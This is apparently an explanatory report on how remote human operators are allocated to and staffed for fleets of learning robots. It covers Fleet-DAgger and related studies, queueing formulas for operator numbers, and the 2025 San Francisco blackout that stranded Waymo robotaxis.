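The lesson is worth giving, but the operator should clear the stair first. Leaving a robot on the stair for ten minutes causes 60 units of harm, at the rate of 6 units a minute assumed earlier. Delaying the lesson by ten minutes adds about 19 seconds of operator time on average, since only a few of the day's requests fall in any ten minutes.

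The two aims conflict more seriously when operators are always busy. The robot with the rack may never get help, or an operator may spend 15 seconds telling it to leave the glass on the worktop. This shortens the queue today, but all 30 robots will ask for help again tomorrow. A service can avoid this by setting aside time for teaching, for example on weekday mornings when few robots need help.

### The formal problem

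Hoque and colleagues call their version of this problem Interactive Fleet Learning. It has N robots, M people and a series of time steps. At each step, an allocation matrix records who is helping whom, with a row for each robot and a column for each person. With three robots and two people, it might look like this:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 0 |
| Robot B | 0 | 0 |
| Robot C | 0 | 1 |

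No row or column can contain more than one 1, because help is always one to one.

The allocation rule chooses the next matrix based on each robot's situation, the previous matrix, the time each person has already spent on an intervention, and the current policy. The policy keeps changing as the robots learn, so a robot facing the dishwasher rack may need a person on Monday and manage alone on Thursday. Rules for fixed software, such as the Whittle index, don't have to account for this change.

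If a robot can still continue, a person teleoperates it, and the software adds each situation and the person's action to the training data. If the robot can't continue, the person performs a hard reset, which adds no training data.

The goal is to maximise the expected return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The total reward covers all robots over the whole period. The total human time is the number of 1s in all the matrices, so each person adds one unit for every step spent helping. The extra 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. In the experiments, a robot earned a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

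### How Fleet-DAgger assigns people

Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods for this problem. They differ only in the priority score they give each robot. At every time step, the software does the following:

1. It calculates a priority score for each robot from the robot's situation and the current policy.
2. It keeps people with their current robots if they are in the middle of a hard reset or haven't yet teleoperated for the minimum intervention time.
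3. It sends everyone else to the robots with the highest scores. A person whose robot still has a high score stays with it.
4. It leaves robots with a score of zero alone, even if someone is free.
5. It lets people control the robots they are helping and the policy control the rest, then adds the people's actions to the training data and updates the policy.

The minimum intervention time stops people from jumping between robots whenever the scores change slightly. Hoque and colleagues tried minimums from 1 to 500 steps in simulation, and 5 gave the best return on human effort. With a minimum of 1, people handed control back too early. With 20 or more, they kept steering robots that no longer needed them while others waited. Long interventions may also teach the policy less, because it needs examples of recovering from its own mistakes, and after a while the robot is in situations produced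 by the person's good driving.

The best minimum intervention length for a real service is probably longer relative to the task, because the simulated supervisors understood each new situation instantly. If understanding it took ten steps, a five-step intervention would occupy a person for 15 steps, and each person could help only a third as many robots.

### Failed robots first, except at the start

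The main method in the study is C.U.R., short for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It gives first priority to robots that have violated a constraint, because they have failed and can do no work until someone performs a hard reset. Next come robots whose policy is uncertain, which give people a chance to demonstrate something new. Robots that are likely to fail soon come last, and rescuing them in time avoids a lengthy reset.

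C.U.R.'s order of priority would be dangerous in a home. Suppose one robot has fallen over in an empty hallway, a second doesn't know where a new bowl goes, and a third is about to knock over a kettle. C.U.R. would rank them in that order. The third robot might not qualify for help at all, because the simulations treated any risk estimate below 0.5 as zero.

C.U.R. also gives failed robots no priority during an opening period, so they stay where they are while people teach the others. Early on, the policy is so poor that a robot soon fails again after a reset. With 100 simulated robots and one person, the robots failed faster than the person could reset them, leaving little time for teaching. Ignoring the failures lets people concentrate on teleoperating fewer robots, and the improved policy then reduces failures across the fleet.

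The opening period lasted between 2.5% and 25% of the simulated operation, depending on the task. C.U.R. completed more tasks with this period than without it. A company could do the same in its own test kitchens, where a fallen robot can be left on the floor for hours. Customers would not accept a robot being left that long, and a fallen robot in a hallway could trip someone.

### What happened with 100 simulated robots

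The ten supervisors in the simulations were programs already trained to do the task well. The robots' policy started with 5,000 examples of what a supervisor would do. Humanoids had to walk without falling in one task, and four-legged robots had to do so in another. In the third, a four-fingered hand had to turn a cube to a target position without dropping it. The results are averages of three runs of 10,000 steps each.

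Hoque and colleagues compared C.U.R. with random allocation, versions of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger adapted to fleets, and a fleet that got extra demonstrations beforehand and then only hard resets. C.U.R. completed the most tasks and had the highest return on human effort in all three environments. Its return was up to 8.8 times that of a competing method, though the margin was smaller on the hand task.

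C.U.R. needed fewer hard resets than the other methods for the walking robots but more for the hand, probably because the hand task was too difficult to learn in the time available and each prompt reset gave the robot another chance to drop the cube. Reset counts can therefore make a method look worse or better than it is. When the study set a very long minimum intervention time, there were few resets because failed robots spent so long waiting for one.

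The return on human effort rose during the runs, which Hoque and colleagues interpret as the methods learning when to stop asking for help. This is plausible, but the ratio would also rise if people worked as much as before and the robots completed more tasks. A service has to track requests and operator time separately to know whether the robots needed less help.

In a further test that better measures how much the help taught the robots, Hoque and colleagues froze the trained policies and ran them for another 10,000 steps, with people available only for hard resets.

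| How people were allocated during training | Humanoid tasks completed | Four-legged tasks completed | Hand tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Adapted EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Adapted ThriftyDAgger | Not tested | Not tested | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Supervisor program acting alone | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

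On the hand task, random allocation produced a policy that completed 22% more tasks than the one trained with C.U.R. On the humanoid task, C.U.R.'s advantage over random allocation was only 3%, well within the variation between runs. With the four-legged robots, C.U.R. did clearly better than random allocation but only matched the adapted EnsembleDAgger.

Much of C.U.R.'s advantage during training may therefore come from prompt resets. Random allocation reset a failed robot only when it happened to assign someone to that robot, whereas in the frozen test every policy got equally prompt resets. Random allocation also has an advantage for teaching because it collects examples from all kinds of situations, including ones in which the policy is confidently wrong. A home service could copy this by occasionally asking an operator to demonstrate an ordinary chore that no robot has requested help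 with.

### Why return on human effort doesn't measure safety

Suppose two allocation rules each run the hypothetical fleet for a day with five operators. Under the first, the robots complete 1,000 chores with 600 minutes of help, and nobody gets hurt. Under the second, they complete 900 chores with 300 minutes of help, but one robot scalds a child. If the only reward is 1 for each completed chore, the second rule has a return of 0.150, which is 80% higher than the first rule's 0.083, despite the injury.

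Subtracting a penalty for the scald makes the second rule score below the first only if the penalty exceeds the value of about 400 completed chores. With a smaller penalty, the saving in operator time outweighs the injury.

The measure also has no direct penalty for leaving a failed robot unattended. A robot lying on the floor uses no human time until somebody helps it, so the only loss is the work it could have done. In one variant of the hand task, robots asked for help only when uncertain. Early in the run, this variant had a much higher return than C.U.R. even though it completed very few tasks, apparently because it used hardly any human time.

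The score also doesn't measure staff costs properly. Total human time counts only the minutes people spend helping, so if a company doubled the number of operators on duty (M) and the amount of help stayed the same, the score would double even though the company paid twice as much in wages for the same work.

Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical fleet might instead try to minimise constraint violations. That measure would still count a dropped towel and a dropped kettle equally unless engineers defined the constraints carefully. A home service should first reject any allocation rule that leads to more serious accidents or missed deadlines than it allows, then compare the rest by return on human effort.

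### Four robot arms and two people

The physical trial used four robot arms at two locations half a mile apart. Each arm had to push a small cube to a target without letting it reach the edge of the workspace. Two of the study's authors supervised, teleoperating the arms over the internet with four keys, one for each direction of push. Each of the four methods had three trials of 250 steps.

C.U.R. again completed the most tasks, with the fewest hard resets and the least idle time, but only by a small margin. Part of the difficulty was that failures are harder to predict from camera images than from the exact positions available in a simulation.

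The other difficulty was that a person may choose either of two equally good pushes when the cube is in a given position, whereas a supervisor program always chooses the same one. After learning from both choices, the policy might assign each a probability of 50%. The trial measured uncertainty by how widely the policy spread its probability over the four pushes, so a robot in this situation would look uncertain even though either push would work. People could then spend time on robots that didn't need them.

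The formal model also assumes that all supervisors act alike, that every hard reset takes the same time and that the network adds no delay, none of which is true of a home service.

### Operators who do the same job differently

Suppose one operator always puts wine glasses at the left end of the dishwasher rack and another always puts them at the right. A policy that learns to output a single position may average the two and lower the glass onto a plate in the middle. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an energy-based model, which gives every possible action a score called its energy. Actions that resemble the demonstrations get low energies, so the two ends of the rack can both have low energies while the middle has a high one. The robot then chooses a low-energy action.

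IIFL, short for Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning, also needs an uncertainty estimate that works when there are several good answers. It uses the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If p and q are the probabilities that two copies of a policy assign to the same action, the divergence is the sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all actions. If either end of the rack will do and both copies give each end 50%, the divergence is zero because the distributions match. If one copy gives the left end 90% and the other gives it 10%, the divergence is about 3.5, and asking a person makes more sense.

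Datta and colleagues report that their method's success rate was 2.8 times higher than that of the alternatives in simulation, and that its return on human effort was 4.5 times higher when a physical robot pushed blocks. The method needs more computing than policies that output an action directly. The ratios don't measure how many hours people worked or whether requests fell. They are better evidence about how to learn from different people than about which robot those people should help first. The method also doesn't separate good habits from bad ones. If a third operator often balances glasses on the edge of the rack, that position will get a low energy too.

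### Sixteen robots that also learn from their own attempts

People need to demonstrate less if robots can learn from working alone. In *Learning while Deploying*, by Wang and colleagues, a critic learns from both successful and failed attempts, and training shifts the policy towards movements the critic rates highly. A robot's failed attempt to open a freezer door can therefore be useful for training even if nobody corrects the robot.

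The 16 robots shared one policy for eight tasks. Four restocked groceries, and the other 12 made tea, juice and cocktails or packed shoes. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the policy averaged 95% over the eight tasks, up from 88% before this deployment period. A policy trained only on demonstrations scored 76%.

The 95% counts complete successes for groceries, but for the longer tasks it averages scores for individual steps, with half a point for a step that was slightly imperfect or needed one retry. A robot that carried out five of six tea-making steps perfectly and then failed to serve the tea would score 83%, so the 95% is not the share of tasks completed. The average for the longer tasks was 91%.

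The training data from before the four-hour run included 337 hours of human demonstrations and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways the robots could fail. These total about 525 hours, nearly nine times the robot time in the run.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many people corrected the robots during the run or how often they intervened, so readers can't tell whether the robots needed less help as they improved. The study didn't compare ways of dividing people among the robots. It also lists the lack of explicit treatment of safety as a limitation of its learning method.

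One of its comparisons does help show how much a policy learns from human corrections. A policy trained on human corrections and successful attempts, but without the critic, averaged 85%. On tea-making, its score fell slightly, from 64% to 60%. Wang and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between human corrections, the problem IIFL tries to solve, may be part of the reason.

The system's delays also affect which robot to help first. In an eight-hour run, a finished attempt typically took 41 seconds to become available for training, and an updated policy took another 38 seconds to reach a robot. Training itself adds time, and robots switch to a new policy only between attempts. If five robots are stuck in front of the same dishwasher rack, teaching one won't free the other four. The operator should therefore rank waiting robots by urgency and count the value of a lesson only for future requests.

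### Ninety-six robots without new corrections

The later phase of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, called Collective Experience Learning, uses no new human corrections. The policy learns only from the robots' own movements in successful attempts. People still label attempts, reset scenes and watch for danger.

Failures determine which successes the policy studies most. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten with the most similar stretches, extends each stretch by a second at both ends, and makes the policy train on those movements more often. The priority of a movement changes as follows:

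new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the movement inside the chosen stretches

A movement that lies entirely inside one stretch gains 1. If no later failure matches it, that gain shrinks to about 0.28 after ten more updates, so training gradually shifts to newer problems. When one robot drops a charger, training can shift towards another robot's successful grasp without a person demonstrating one. With 16 robots packing phones into boxes, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of test attempts, compared with 64.2% when training weighted all successes equally.

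Across five tasks, the average success rate was 36.3% after training on demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections and 97.3% after the robots learned from their own attempts. Human teaching provided most of the improvement, and the final phase removed most of the remaining failures. The final phase also needed a large fleet. On the phone-packing task, training with eight robots made the policy worse, while training with 96 raised its success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had far more attempts to learn from.

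Learning from human corrections did not scale as well. As the number of robots grew, performance levelled off on two tasks and fell on a third. This may be because people could not watch and correct so many robots, but the data also changed in other ways, and the experiment didn't vary the number of people separately.

Even without corrections, the 96 robots needed a lot of human work. In just under seven hours of operation, they made 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute, and people had to label every attempt and reset every scene. Assuming this took 30 seconds per attempt, it would occupy about 12 people without a break. The paper doesn't give the actual number of people.

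The robots sent no help requests during this phase, so there was no request rate to reduce. On the phone-packing task, the failure rate dropped from 20.8% to 1.7%, which should greatly reduce the need for rescue in a working service. But the improvement didn't remove the work of labeling and resetting, which successful attempts needed just as failed ones did.

The experiment didn't test allocation either, though it seems to have had an allocation problem. Outside the lunch break, only 65 of the 96 robots were doing the task on average. Faults took up just 1.3% of robot time, so the idle robots were probably mostly waiting for resets or being reset. Resetting the robots in a different order might have produced more training data with the same people.

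The final policies also did better than people controlling the same robots, succeeding in 97% of attempts compared with an average of about 81% for six teleoperators. A person may still help by taking over when a robot is stuck, but could now make the result worse by running the whole task. As a policy improves, a service therefore needs to check whether its operators still handle the situations it sends them better than the policy does.

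Learning from successful attempts could ease the conflict in homes between teaching robots and handling urgent problems. If robots can learn from each other how to load the unfamiliar rack, operators can spend more time on urgent problems with pans and stairs. But if none of the robots can load a rack, somebody may still have to demonstrate it. Homes also have no staff to label each attempt. A resident could tap a button to confirm that the dishes are done, but might not notice a cracked glass at the back of the rack, and the whole fleet would then practise the movements that cracked it.

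## Calculating how many operators a fleet needs

If a home robot can safely wait for only 30 seconds, an operator has to be free within that time. Whether one is free depends on how many operators are on duty, how often robots ask for help and how long each request takes to handle.

### How many robots one person can look after

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control effectively. The basic formula, associated with Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore its performance.

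fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 stands for the robot that the person is currently helping. Suppose each robot in the hypothetical fleet works alone for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of help. The fan-out is 57/3 + 1 = 20, so 100 robots would need five operators. Three minutes an hour is the same workload as the two 90-second takeovers assumed earlier.

The formula only works if each robot asks for help just as the operator finishes with the last one. In practice, two robots sometimes ask at once, and at other times none needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, therefore added waiting times to the calculation. Course slides on their work by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list three kinds of wait. A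 drone waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, while the operator is busy with other drones, and while the operator is slow to respond because they have lost track of the situation.

In a simulation of identical drones working independently, including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Loss of awareness was the largest source of delay. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions, even though such a system should reduce the other two waits. These reductions would lower the fan-out of 20 to fewer than seven robots per operator in the worst case and about 13 in the highly automated system. The percentages may not apply to home robots, but the 36% drop is a useful warning for any service whose robots request help themselves, because hiring more people doesn't help an operator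 understand an unfamiliar kitchen faster.

Experiments with people give only a rough idea of how many robots one person can supervise. Participants managed three simulated robots each in the *ThriftyDAgger* study and twelve each in Swamy and colleagues' study, but neither experiment aimed to find the number of robots at which a person's performance starts to fall, and the tasks were too different to compare. A single number might not be enough anyway. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings propose a set of measures for deciding together how many robots a team should have, how autonomous they should be, and when that should change.

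### Switching between robots and getting tired

The time an operator spends switching to another robot matters less the longer the operator then stays with it. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated remote drivers who needed up to three minutes to take over a truck. They considered this delay negligible because each driver then stayed for a whole trip. But if a home robot needs only three minutes of help, and the operator takes one minute longer than planned to make sense of the kitchen, the workload rises by a third.

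Less evidence is available on fatigue. Madadi and colleagues needed a limit on continuous remote driving but found no experiments to base one on, so they used the limit for truck drivers, which is 4.5 hours followed by 45 minutes of rest.

Robotaxi and truck companies schedule shifts and breaks for their remote staff differently. According to Interiano, Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. May Mobility's staff get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and do just under seven hours of active work per shift, according to its letter to Markey. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break. Waymo lets its agents log out whenever they are tired and automatically reassigns their tasks. None of the letters reports how errors or handling times change over a shift, so they don't show which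 arrangement works best.

### A workload of five needs more than five operators

If 100 robots each ask for help once an hour and each request takes three minutes, the fleet creates 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep five operators constantly busy. With exactly five on duty, operators can't make up the time they spend waiting for requests, so the queue eventually grows without limit.

Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out how many extra people they need. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators of self-driving vehicles. The formula gives the probability that a new request has to wait, from the workload A and the number of operators N:

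P(wait) = T / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + T)

where T = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

Each term in the denominator is the relative weight of a possible situation. The 1 stands for no operators busy, A for one busy, A²/2! for two busy, and so on. T covers every situation in which all operators are busy, however long the queue. With A = 5 and N = 8, T is 25.8 and the other terms add up to 128.6, so P(wait) = 25.8 / 154.5, or about 17%.

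Two further formulas give the waiting times:

mean wait = P(wait) × handling time / (N − A)

share waiting longer than t = P(wait) × e^(−(N − A) × t / handling time)

| Operators on duty | Time spent helping | Requests that wait at all | Mean wait | Wait over 30 seconds | Wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 106 seconds | 50% | 30% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 29 seconds | 23% | 9% |
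| 8 | 63% | 17% | 10 seconds | 10% | 2% |

Going from six operators to seven cuts the mean wait by 77 seconds, and adding an eighth cuts it by another 19. Eight operators spend more than a third of their time idle, but that spare time keeps the queue short. A manager who removes two of them to improve efficiency makes the average robot wait ten times as long.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that operators are interchangeable and serve robots in order of arrival, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. If every job took exactly three minutes, waits would be roughly half as long. If 80% of jobs took one minute and 20% took 11, the average would still be three minutes, but the mean wait with eight operators would rise from 10 seconds to about 14.

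Errors in the average handling time affect the wait much more. If operators slow down by 10% late in a shift, the mean wait with eight on duty doubles to about 20 seconds. If each request takes four minutes instead of three, because the company forgot to count the time operators need to understand the scene, the mean wait rises to 96 seconds. Before deciding how many operators to hire, a company should therefore time its operators on requests from unfamiliar homes, starting when they open each request.

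### Why a ten-second average can mislead

With eight operators, the average wait is 10 seconds because about 83% of robots get help immediately and the other 17% wait a minute on average. Two or three robots an hour wait more than two minutes. A delay that long is harmless when a robot is unsure where the plates go, but not when it is blocking a stair.

A better approach is to count how often a robot waits longer than it safely can. Suppose five of the fleet's 100 requests an hour come from robots that can safely wait only 30 seconds. If eight operators answer requests in the order they arrive, one of these robots waits too long about every two hours. With ten operators, it happens about every 13 hours.

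Changing the allocation rule to send the five urgent requests straight to the front of the queue also helps. Eight operators then miss the 30-second limit about once every four hours instead of every two. The remaining misses happen when every operator is busy with another robot and none finishes in time. Preventing them requires more operators, a rule for interrupting less urgent work, or a fallback state that lets the robot wait longer. Improving the fallback may be the cheapest option, since it protects the robot at any hour and with any number of staff.

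### Robots that have stopped can't ask again

Suppose a bad software update makes every robot ask for help twice an hour. The workload doubles to ten operators' worth, but there are only eight operators. They can handle 160 requests an hour and 200 arrive, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After one hour, a new request would have 40 others ahead of it and wait about 15 minutes. Erlang C gives no upper limit on how long the wait can become.

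The queue can't actually grow forever, because there are only 100 robots and a robot waiting for help doesn't send new requests. A finite-source model accounts for this by lowering the request rate as more robots stop. If each working robot asks for help once an hour and ten have stopped, the other 90 send 90 requests an hour instead of 100.

The calculation assigns a weight to each possible number of stopped robots, starting with a weight of 1 for none. The weight for n + 1 stopped robots is:

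weight(n + 1) = weight(n) × (100 − n) × r / (the smaller of n + 1 and N)

Here r is the handling time divided by the average time a robot works between requests, or 3/60 = 0.05 in the original example. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of that number of stopped robots. The average queue length and mean wait can then be calculated from these probabilities.

| Situation | Mean wait, Erlang C | Mean wait, finite-source model |
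|---|---|---|
| 5 operators, one request per hour | No limit | 180 seconds |
| 6 operators, one request per hour | 106 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 7 operators, one request per hour | 29 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 8 operators, one request per hour | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 8 operators, two requests per hour | No limit | 295 seconds |

The two models assume slightly different demand. In the finite-source model, a robot requests help once per hour of work, so even with no queue the fleet sends about 95 requests an hour instead of 100. Much of the remaining difference is because stopped robots send no new requests, which reduces demand when the queue is longest.

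Even with the shorter waits, an overloaded service leaves many robots stopped. At two requests per hour, the queue settles at about 13 robots, with another eight receiving help, so on average 21 of the 100 robots aren't working. The queue stops growing only because these robots aren't doing chores and so make no new requests. A company should therefore track how many robots have stopped, as well as how long they wait.

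Erlang C is usually good enough when operators have time to spare, and it errs on the safe side in this example. The finite-source model is more accurate for a small fleet or a busy team. Both models overestimate waits if many robots solve their own problems while waiting, as Waymo says its vehicles do. Neither is reliable when many robots ask for help at once for the same reason, because both assume that one robot's request doesn't make others more likely.

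### How published estimates compare

#### Ten robots learning to put things back

*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how busy one operator would be with ten robots that practise tasks such as placing a disk on a rod. Each robot alternates between the task and its reverse, so taking the disk off sets up the next attempt. When this automatic reset fails, the robot returns its arm to a home position and a person restores the scene.

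The estimate of operator workload for ten robots comes from measuring one robot and multiplying by ten. On the test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten robots would occupy an operator 30.8% of the time (10 × 42 / 1,365). The figures for the other tasks were 8.5%, 22.3% and 23.6%.

Qiao and colleagues warn that these averages don't limit the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times. If alerts arrived at random on the test-tube task, the operator would already be busy for roughly three in ten of them. The researchers suggest staggering the robots' practice sessions to spread the alerts out, but didn't test this.

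The help was also quick. The automatic reset failed in 17.5% of cycles on the test-tube task. If that rate held over the robot's 60 practice attempts, it failed about ten times and each recovery took four seconds. A remote operator who first needed 50 seconds to understand each scene would spend more than 13 times as long on the same failures, so ten robots would need about four operators instead of a third of one. The published figures may suit a laboratory where somebody is already watching the robots, but they are of little use for estimating how many operators a remote service for homes would need.

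#### Trucks that need a driver for every trip

In Madadi and colleagues' freight simulation, a truck needs a remote driver for every trip, and there are no help requests. The simulation therefore resembles 1X's booked chores more than a fleet of mostly autonomous robots. A company can employ fewer drivers than it has trucks only because drivers can switch to other trucks during loading and unloading.

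The simulation used a model of freight traffic in the Dutch province of South Holland, with more than 124,000 truck tours on an average day, and assumed that remote drivers handled 1% of them. It varied the number of drivers per truck, the takeover time, the start time and the length of the working day. In the hardest case, with 0.3 drivers per truck, a three-minute takeover and a nine-hour day starting at 5 am, trucks that had to queue waited 85 minutes on average. Completing all the tours took 86% longer than with a driver in every truck.

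In the same case, nearly 150 trucks were waiting for a driver at the morning peak, even though the drivers were driving, taking over or resting for only 72% of the time. The 72% average includes periods when few trucks needed a driver. With 0.5 drivers per truck, the average wait fell to between four and ten minutes, and with 0.6 it almost disappeared.

A parked truck can wait ten minutes, so the cheapest staffing level may be one that allows some queues. In one comparison, halving the number of drivers from 250 to 125 lengthened the working day from 560 to 598 minutes but reduced labour costs by 47%. That figure excludes the cost of idle trucks and unreliable deliveries. The same wait would be harder to justify for a home service, partly because something could happen to the robot or a resident in the meantime.

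#### All driving in the United States

Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support every car journey in the United States if all vehicles drove themselves. The estimate assumes that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test vehicles disengaged from autonomous driving in California in 2018, and that each request takes an operator five minutes.

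Americans' vehicles are in use for about 101 billion hours a year, so about 12 million are on the road at an average moment. At Goodall's rates, those vehicles would keep only about 2,400 operators busy. The much larger total presumably also covers shifts, rush hours and spare capacity.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each vehicle requests help once every 397 hours. That figure comes from disengagements during testing, and requests for advice may be much more common. If a vehicle requested help once every 40 hours, the average workload would be about ten times as high. Goodall's total implies around 600 moving vehicles for every operator employed, whereas the earlier rough estimate for Waymo was 17 to 34 for every agent on duty. Waymo's smaller fleet and its need to answer within seconds may explain part of the gap, but its vehicles probably also request help far more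 often than once every 397 hours.

The assumption that help takes five minutes is just as uncertain. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, used a Waymo rate of one disengagement per 11,154 miles, which matches Goodall's if vehicles average 28 miles an hour. But they assumed that help takes one minute, so their workload would be a fifth of Goodall's even before any choice about how long a vehicle should wait.

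### Larger fleets need fewer operators per robot

Daw and colleagues also calculated how many operators ten US metropolitan areas would need at rush hour. In their system, each vehicle sends several simulated versions of its situation to different operators at once. The number of versions affects the total number of operators needed but not the comparison between cities. Los Angeles has 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many operators. Its operators would be busy 84% of the time, compared with 75% in Minneapolis.

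Random peaks tend to even out in a large fleet, so it needs proportionally less spare capacity. A common shortcut, the square-root staffing rule, sets the number of operators at:

N = A + z × √A

The value of z depends on how long a wait the company will accept. In the hypothetical fleet, z is about 1.3 because there are eight operators for a workload of five. With 10,000 robots, the workload is 500 and the same z gives about 530 operators, or 19 robots per operator instead of 12.5. The advantage disappears if the company splits its operators into small teams that can't help each other.

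### Time of day

Suppose the fleet still averages 100 requests an hour over a ten-hour day, but sends 70 an hour in the five quieter hours and 130 an hour in the five busier ones. With eight operators all day, Erlang C gives mean waits of about one second in the quiet hours and 58 seconds in the busy ones. Most requests arrive in the busy hours, so the average wait per request over the day is 38 seconds, almost four times the wait predicted for a steady 100 requests an hour.

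Moving two operators from the quiet hours to the busy ones solves most of the problem and keeps the total at 80 operator-hours. The mean wait would be 13 seconds with six operators in the quiet hours and eight seconds with ten in the busy hours.

Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day and uses forecasts of trips and mileage to decide how many agents it needs. Zoox monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Similarly, a home service could postpone laundry and vacuuming when operators are busy. Postponing chores would be better than raising the threshold for requesting help, because a robot that hasn't started a chore can't get stuck in the middle of it.

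A company also has to employ many more operators than it has on duty at any one time. Keeping eight people on duty around the clock takes 1,344 hours a week. With May Mobility's breaks, a person who works five shifts a week is active for about 35 hours, so the company would need 39 people before allowing for holidays and illness. The fleet would have 12.5 robots for each operator on duty but fewer than three for each operator employed.

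### Repeat requests and better robots

A robot that gets stuck again soon after an operator leaves adds to the workload. If 20% of all requests lead to another one, every 100 original problems generate 125 requests, because some of the repeats lead to further repeats. This raises the workload from 5 to 6.25 and the mean wait with eight operators from 10 seconds to about 43.

Spending a little longer on each request can therefore reduce the workload. If watching the robot for another 15 seconds halved the repeat rate to 10%, the workload would fall from 6.25 to about 6.0. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time. A service that assessed only handling time would encourage operators to leave too early, and it would then record many quick requests instead of fewer successful ones.

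As robots improve, they should ask for help less often. Waymo says that better software has materially reduced its requests per mile, though it hasn't published the rate. If the hypothetical fleet's requests fell by half, to 50 an hour, the workload would drop to 2.5. The company would then need five operators to keep the mean wait below 10 seconds, because with four the mean wait would be 38 seconds. The team would shrink from eight operators to five, rather than by half, because a smaller team needs proportionally more spare capacity.

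The saving may be smaller still if the robots learn to solve the easy problems first. Suppose requests fall by half but the remaining ones take five minutes on average instead of three. The workload then drops only from 5 to about 4.2. Seven operators would give a mean wait of 17 seconds, so the company would still need eight to keep it to 10 seconds or less. Before promising investors more robots per operator, the company should measure how long requests take without the easy ones that the next software update will remove.

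## Preparing for many robots asking at once

Erlang C and the finite-source model both assume that robots get into trouble independently, so when one robot drops a spoon, another across the city is no more likely to need help. In a request surge, a shared cause makes many robots ask for help within a short time, and a team large enough for an ordinary day can fall far behind in a minute.

A single power cut can make 40 of the 100 robots in the hypothetical fleet ask for help in the same minute. If the fleet's 100 requests an hour arrived independently, the chance of this in any given minute would be about 2 in 10⁴⁰.

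If all eight operators are free and each request takes three minutes, they help the 40 robots in five groups of eight. The last group waits 12 minutes, and the average wait is six minutes instead of ten seconds. The other 60 robots still send about one new request a minute between them, so the queue takes roughly 23 minutes to clear. Under first come, first served, a robot that has unrelated trouble with a hot pan five minutes into the surge waits about ten minutes. The scenes may also be stranger than usual, and if each takes four minutes to handle, the last of the 40 robots waits 16 minutes.

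The timing and duration of a surge in requests depend on its cause. A power cut darkens every kitchen in a district at once, so robots running a policy trained in lit rooms become uncertain at the same time. During a network fault, robots can't send requests, so operators receive none from them until the connection returns and the requests arrive together. A faulty update keeps the request rate high, so the queue may not clear until engineers remove the update. An unfamiliar object, such as a supermarket chain's new milk carton, reaches homes over several days, so the extra requests may look like random variation until someone compares them.

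### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, reports that the outage affected more than 130,000 customers and that Waymo's Bay Area fleet had more than 800 robotaxis.

Waymo says its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their precautionary confirmation requests created a backlog. Requesting confirmation had worked in smaller outages, but those are a poor guide to large ones because a queue forms only once requests outnumber free operators. In the hypothetical fleet, for example, no robot waits if eight send requests at once.

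Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) follows the evening through Mayor Daniel Lurie's text messages. At 4 pm Waymo said it was still serving the city. At 5:46 pm Lurie told Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 pm. It directed its vehicles to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. Lurie kept texting the locations of stuck vehicles. At 8:24 pm Mawakana replied that they were all clear. Her teams had cleared them before 7 pm but hadn't told him, and she apologised.

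### What city officials reported

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and that the city's first responders removed at least two of them. At least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

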